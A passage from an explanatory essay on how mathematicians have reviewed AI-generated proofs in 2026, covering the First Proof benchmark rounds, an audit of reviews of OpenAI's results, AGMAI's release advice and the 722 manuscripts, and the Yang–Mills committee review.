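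Navier–Stokes is close to the opposite case. The blow-up has no immediate practical use, because real fluids are made of molecules, and engineers will go on using the equations as before. Buckmaster hoped for a new toolkit for understanding complicated flows, which could eventually lead to better models of turbulence, and that toolkit has to come from the method. Because of the Lean check, mathematicians know that the method is worth looking for and that nobody should spend another decade trying to prove statement C false, but they still lack most of what they wanted from the problem.

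Somebody could still rewrite the proof to make it readable, but the profession gives people little reason to. In the second reply, M. Levent Doğan of LMU Munich agrees with the medallists about understanding, but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He finds it strange to blame machines for producing results efficiently, and says the medallists missed a chance to call for different rewards. A mathematician who spent a year making OpenAI's 166 pages readable would be doing what the statement asks for, but that work might not help them get a job.

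## Mathematicians reviewing many AI proofs

Specialists had one long manuscript to study for Navier–Stokes, and four weeks later OpenAI released 722 more. By then, mathematicians had some practice from refereeing AI proofs in batches of ten for part of the year.

### Ten questions with hidden answers

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had already answered each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less. As in the shadow evaluation of research agents, the answers were not online, so a system could not look them up.

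The team posted encrypted answers and made them readable about a week later. Anyone could try any AI system, with full internet access, but the rules excluded human mathematical help. There was no grading scheme. A question can have several correct proofs, so an expert has to read each answer rather than just compare it with the author's.

Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that when the team tried public models, the models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. A sketch of the proof for another question had been online, but the models still couldn't complete it.

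OpenAI spent a week on the questions, using unreleased models and "expert feedback" from mathematicians. Its chief scientist said that six of its ten answers had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that OpenAI later revised its view of an answer it had considered likely correct, after experts and others criticised it. So even a company with help from mathematicians could misjudge a proof that looked convincing.

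Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, later estimated that AI had solved six to eight of the ten questions (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). Nobody had formally graded the answers. The score therefore ranges from two to eight, depending on which models and how much human help one counts, and on who decides what is correct.

### A second round with referees

The organisers fixed most of these flaws in June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four systems on ten new maths problems. The systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic programs that call public models. The organisers ran every system themselves, so they knew nobody had helped it. Each system got the problems once and had 24 hours. Its developers had to use publicly available models and let the organisers publish all the code, logs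 and answers.

Contributors also had to write down beforehand what was new in their own proof and how hard it had been to find. Before the test began, the organisers then tried the problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes each. None of the models solved any of the final ten.

Thirty specialists met at Harvard to grade the answers, with two or three referees for each. Referees saw each answer under a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so that they would not know which system had produced it. They gave most weight to correctness and also commented on novelty, exposition and citations.

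| Grade | Meaning | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only disagreements about style | Yes |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | Yes |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | No |
| Reject | No clear way to save the approach | No |

Referees classed an error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the fix themselves, and as major otherwise. This is a good test because it measures how much work is left for the reviewer.

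At least one of the four systems passed on seven of the ten problems. On two others, the best answer needed major revisions, and on the last, no system made much progress. The headline figure combines the four systems' results, so it can be higher than any single system's score. For example, four systems that each had an independent one-in-four chance of solving each problem would together solve about seven.

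Problems that were hard for people were not always hard for the AI systems. One system solved a problem about random heat flow that had taken three specialists four to five weeks, and its new approach impressed the referees. The problem that every system failed had taken its author, Larry Guth, about two weeks at a third of his working time.

The contributors' statements were also useful for a problem that Richard Schwartz had adapted from his own published theorem about paper Möbius bands. He wrote beforehand that someone who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years, and that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved it, all by translating his proof. Several answers copied his phrasing line by line, including his labels for points, without citing him.

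Under the grading rules, referees had to pass any correct and comprehensible solution with at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations or writing. A pass therefore means that the mathematics was right or nearly right, but the paper might still be unpublishable.

The referees most often complained that the systems wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail but explained the difficult ones too briefly, sometimes with a phrase like "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the claim. Referees need the detail in the difficult steps, because a specialist can fill in the routine ones.

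### OpenAI's ten results and the audit of their reviews

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the arguments and that OpenAI staff, who helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs, take responsibility for their correctness. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

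First Proof's organisers had chosen the problems and the referees. Here OpenAI chose the problems, and whoever was interested did the reviewing. Sienicki and Sienicki collected 18 reports on the ten results, between one and three for each, and assessed what the reports had established. They call this an audit and say openly that it is not a new reconstruction of all ten proofs. For each objection, they ask which of four things it is:

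- a **confirmed error**, such as a false statement or a counterexample
- an **unresolved gap**, where the paper doesn't justify a step the proof needs
- an **omission in the writing**, which a reader can fill in without changing the claim
- **incomplete verification**, where the reviewer did not check deeply enough to say either way.

They confirmed no errors in the main results. The most specific objection turned out to be the reviewers' mistake. It concerned quantum parallel repetition, the study of how much harder it is to win every copy of a game when players play many copies at once. The manuscript had a condition on the probability of losing, written as W with a bar over it. The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be on the probability of winning. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, which was not in the paper.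 Sienicki and Sienicki had contributed to that review, and they want the withdrawn objection to stay on record with the reason for its withdrawal.

The most serious remaining doubt is about a proof of an inequality known as Ehrhart's volume conjecture. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and another asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check. The second reviewer had no counterexample, so the audit classes the case as incomplete verification.

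Later research provides a different sort of check.

| OpenAI's result | Later work | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A group that cannot be approximated by permutations of finite sets | Two papers reuse the mechanism to build further examples | The mechanism, though neither paper checks every line |
| Infinitely many counterexamples to Connes's rigidity conjecture | Zhou independently finds a pair | The conjecture is false, but the infinite family is unconfirmed |
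| Limits on approximating the closest point of a lattice | Song proves a stronger limit | OpenAI's conclusion, if the definitions match |
| Ehrhart's inequality | Liu studies when the two sides are equal | Nothing about the proof of the inequality |

The third row is the strongest. A lattice is a regular grid of points in *n* dimensions, and the task is to find the grid point closest to a given target. OpenAI's theorem is that it is hard even to find a point within a factor of n<sup>1/400</sup> of the smallest distance. Song's theorem is the same for a factor of almost n<sup>1/8</sup>. In a million dimensions, these factors are about 1.035 and 5.6. Getting within a factor of 1.035 is at least as hard as getting within 5.6, so someone who trusts Song's proof can accept OpenAI's conclusion without reading OpenAI's proof.

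The audit is useful mainly because it identifies what nobody has checked. It is weaker as a verdict on the ten results, because the people who wrote it also organised the review project and took part in it, and they used AI to help write it. They warn that 18 reports do not mean 18 independent reviewers. Three of the results have only one report each.

Experts complained more about credit than about correctness. Scientific American reports that experts who read the nearly 250-page paper said two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent literature without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. The audit makes a milder complaint of this kind about a result on the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix. The reviewers thought the proof was very likely correct, but its general tools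 were already known, and only the constructions that made them work for the permanent were new. Checking the proofs in Lean can't settle either complaint, because it doesn't show who had an idea first.

### AGMAI's recommendations and the 722 manuscripts

In September, OpenAI said that a newer model had solved more than 100 further open problems, but didn't say which. At the same time, it announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an external board, and they formed an independent group instead. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, take no payment. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that, apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public.

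The group asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release the results and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If companies do so anyway, its advice depends on whether anyone fully understands the result. A mathematician who fully understands a proof should publish it in the usual way, with a preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody does, the company should have its models search for earlier work and cite it, even if the model found the same idea independently. The models should also rewrite the proof as a normal paper with a friendly introduction. The company should pay for people to work on understanding the proof, but existing nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money.

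OpenAI published its results on 6 October, after consulting the group. The release contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families, where a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* give enough detail to compare the release with the group's advice.

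| AGMAI's advice | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did neither |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Did so for 10 of the 372 families |
| Give the time and cost for each result | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
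| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Released Lean proofs for many of the results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it had posed roughly 4,000 problems in total |
| Fund work on understanding the results | Promised to fund workshops and conferences |

The figure of 4,000 is an improvement on August, when readers had no total, but they still can't calculate a success rate from it. There is about one family for every 11 problems. However, International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. The remaining problems may include both failures and solutions that OpenAI left out.

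Without the prompts, readers also can't tell how much of a hint the model received. OpenAI says that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

Engadget says AGMAI confirmed the results, but International Business Times says the group has not endorsed them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that AGMAI called the release the start of a process. Others objected to releasing everything at once. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that a mathematicians' association called the release a show of power rather than scholarship and asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI.

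OpenAI concedes that some of the results without Lean proofs may contain errors. It records corrections as new versions and keeps the old versions public, so outsiders can count the corrections and see what the errors were. A low count would be hard to interpret, because a manuscript with no corrections could be correct or could be unread.

### Choosing what to read

First Proof needed 30 specialists to grade 39 short answers. At the same rate, 722 manuscripts would take more than 550 specialists, even if none was longer than First Proof's limit of 12 pages. Nobody has organised a review of that size, so readers have to choose which manuscripts to read.

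Much of the early attention went to famous problems. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says a person who proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal". This was also one of the manuscripts that a person had edited for readability. OpenAI therefore influences what people read by choosing which papers to edit and which ten families get a summary of the model's reasoning.

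A reader's choice should also depend on their goal. Someone looking for ideas can start with results that have a Lean proof, since they won't waste effort on a false theorem as long as the formal statement matches the intended one. Someone who wants to catch errors should start with results that lack a Lean proof and that others are likely to build on. The August audit suggests that readers can also save time by checking whether anyone has already reused the method or proved something stronger.

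Readers usually use lemmas to find their way through a paper. A lemma normally marks a step worth remembering, often because the proof uses it several times. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) tested whether this holds for AI proofs by comparing 96 projects from OpenAI's Lean library with mathlib, Lean's main library. It measured each proof's size with and without its intermediate claims. Removing the claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs smaller, compared with 13% of mathlib's.

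He also measured how much each proof saved by proving a repeated piece once and reusing it. For example, a 20-line argument that occurs five times takes 100 lines if written out each time, but about 25 if stated once and cited five times. Mathlib's proofs achieved 73% of the possible savings, and OpenAI's achieved 31%. Part of that gap comes from automated procedures, which generate long stretches of proof. Among proofs that don't use them, the figures were 86% and 55%.

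These measurements are of Lean code, and the manuscripts may be better structured. Mathlib is also a demanding comparison, because people build it for reuse. But the result agrees with what mathematicians said about the Navier–Stokes paper, that they couldn't tell the important steps from the routine ones. If many lemmas contribute nothing to the proof, a reader who starts with the lemmas will spend a lot of time on unimportant ones.

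### Yang–Mills: announced in October, released a month later

OpenAI's next big claim concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind physicists' account of the forces between particles. The Clay Institute's prize problem has two parts, to show that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and to show that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the first part. This time, it gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, led by David Gross, who kept it private. OpenAI did release its model's work on two other problems the same day.

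*Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a critical post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model had finished the written proof on 9 September. The company then waited until the Lean version was complete on 16 October. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before distributing it. Its members later explained that they had not expected or asked for such an important claim, and thought they were responsible for checking it first.

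There is a reasonable case for having a few people who know the field check the proof early. It is about seven times as long as the Navier–Stokes manuscript, and if it had been wrong, hundreds of people could have wasted weeks on it.

This secrecy was a problem because OpenAI had already announced the result, yet nobody outside the committee could examine the argument. Journals also keep papers private during review, but they don't normally advertise the theorem first. Mathematicians at the London meeting in October said that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress, Hindustan Times reports. AGMAI also called for immediate release, according to the Columbia blog.

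On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied that the theory's existence had been proved. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee's members had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the prize problem. They said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Comparing the code with the problem doesn't require keeping the manuscript secret. Outsiders had found the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code within a month, which was possible only because both were public.

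The formal statement also needs more scrutiny here than it did for Navier–Stokes. A commenter on the Columbia blog explained that constructing some quantum theory that obeys the accepted axioms isn't enough, because the result could be a trivial theory of particles that never interact, built in a complicated way. Someone has to show that the result is really Yang–Mills theory, and the commenter had not seen a standard list of checks for that. Physicists' judgement is useful here, which is a reason to ask many of them.

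After further criticism, the committee released the manuscript and its assessments about a month after the announcement. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on the Columbia blog, the assessments of the main result mostly compare the Lean code with the written claims, and those of two additional theories in the manuscript are highly incomplete. OpenAI had called one of these theories a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. The post criticizes it for lacking a Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their mass.

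The post also denies that the proof solves half of the prize problem, which contradicts the committee. Its author is openly hostile to the project and had looked only briefly at some of the material, so his verdict should not count for more than the committee's. His point about the Higgs field is easier to assess, because other physicists can now check whether the manuscript contains one.

Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, called the proof a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work. According to Mint, the proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap, and guesses that a proof of it is "pretty far off".
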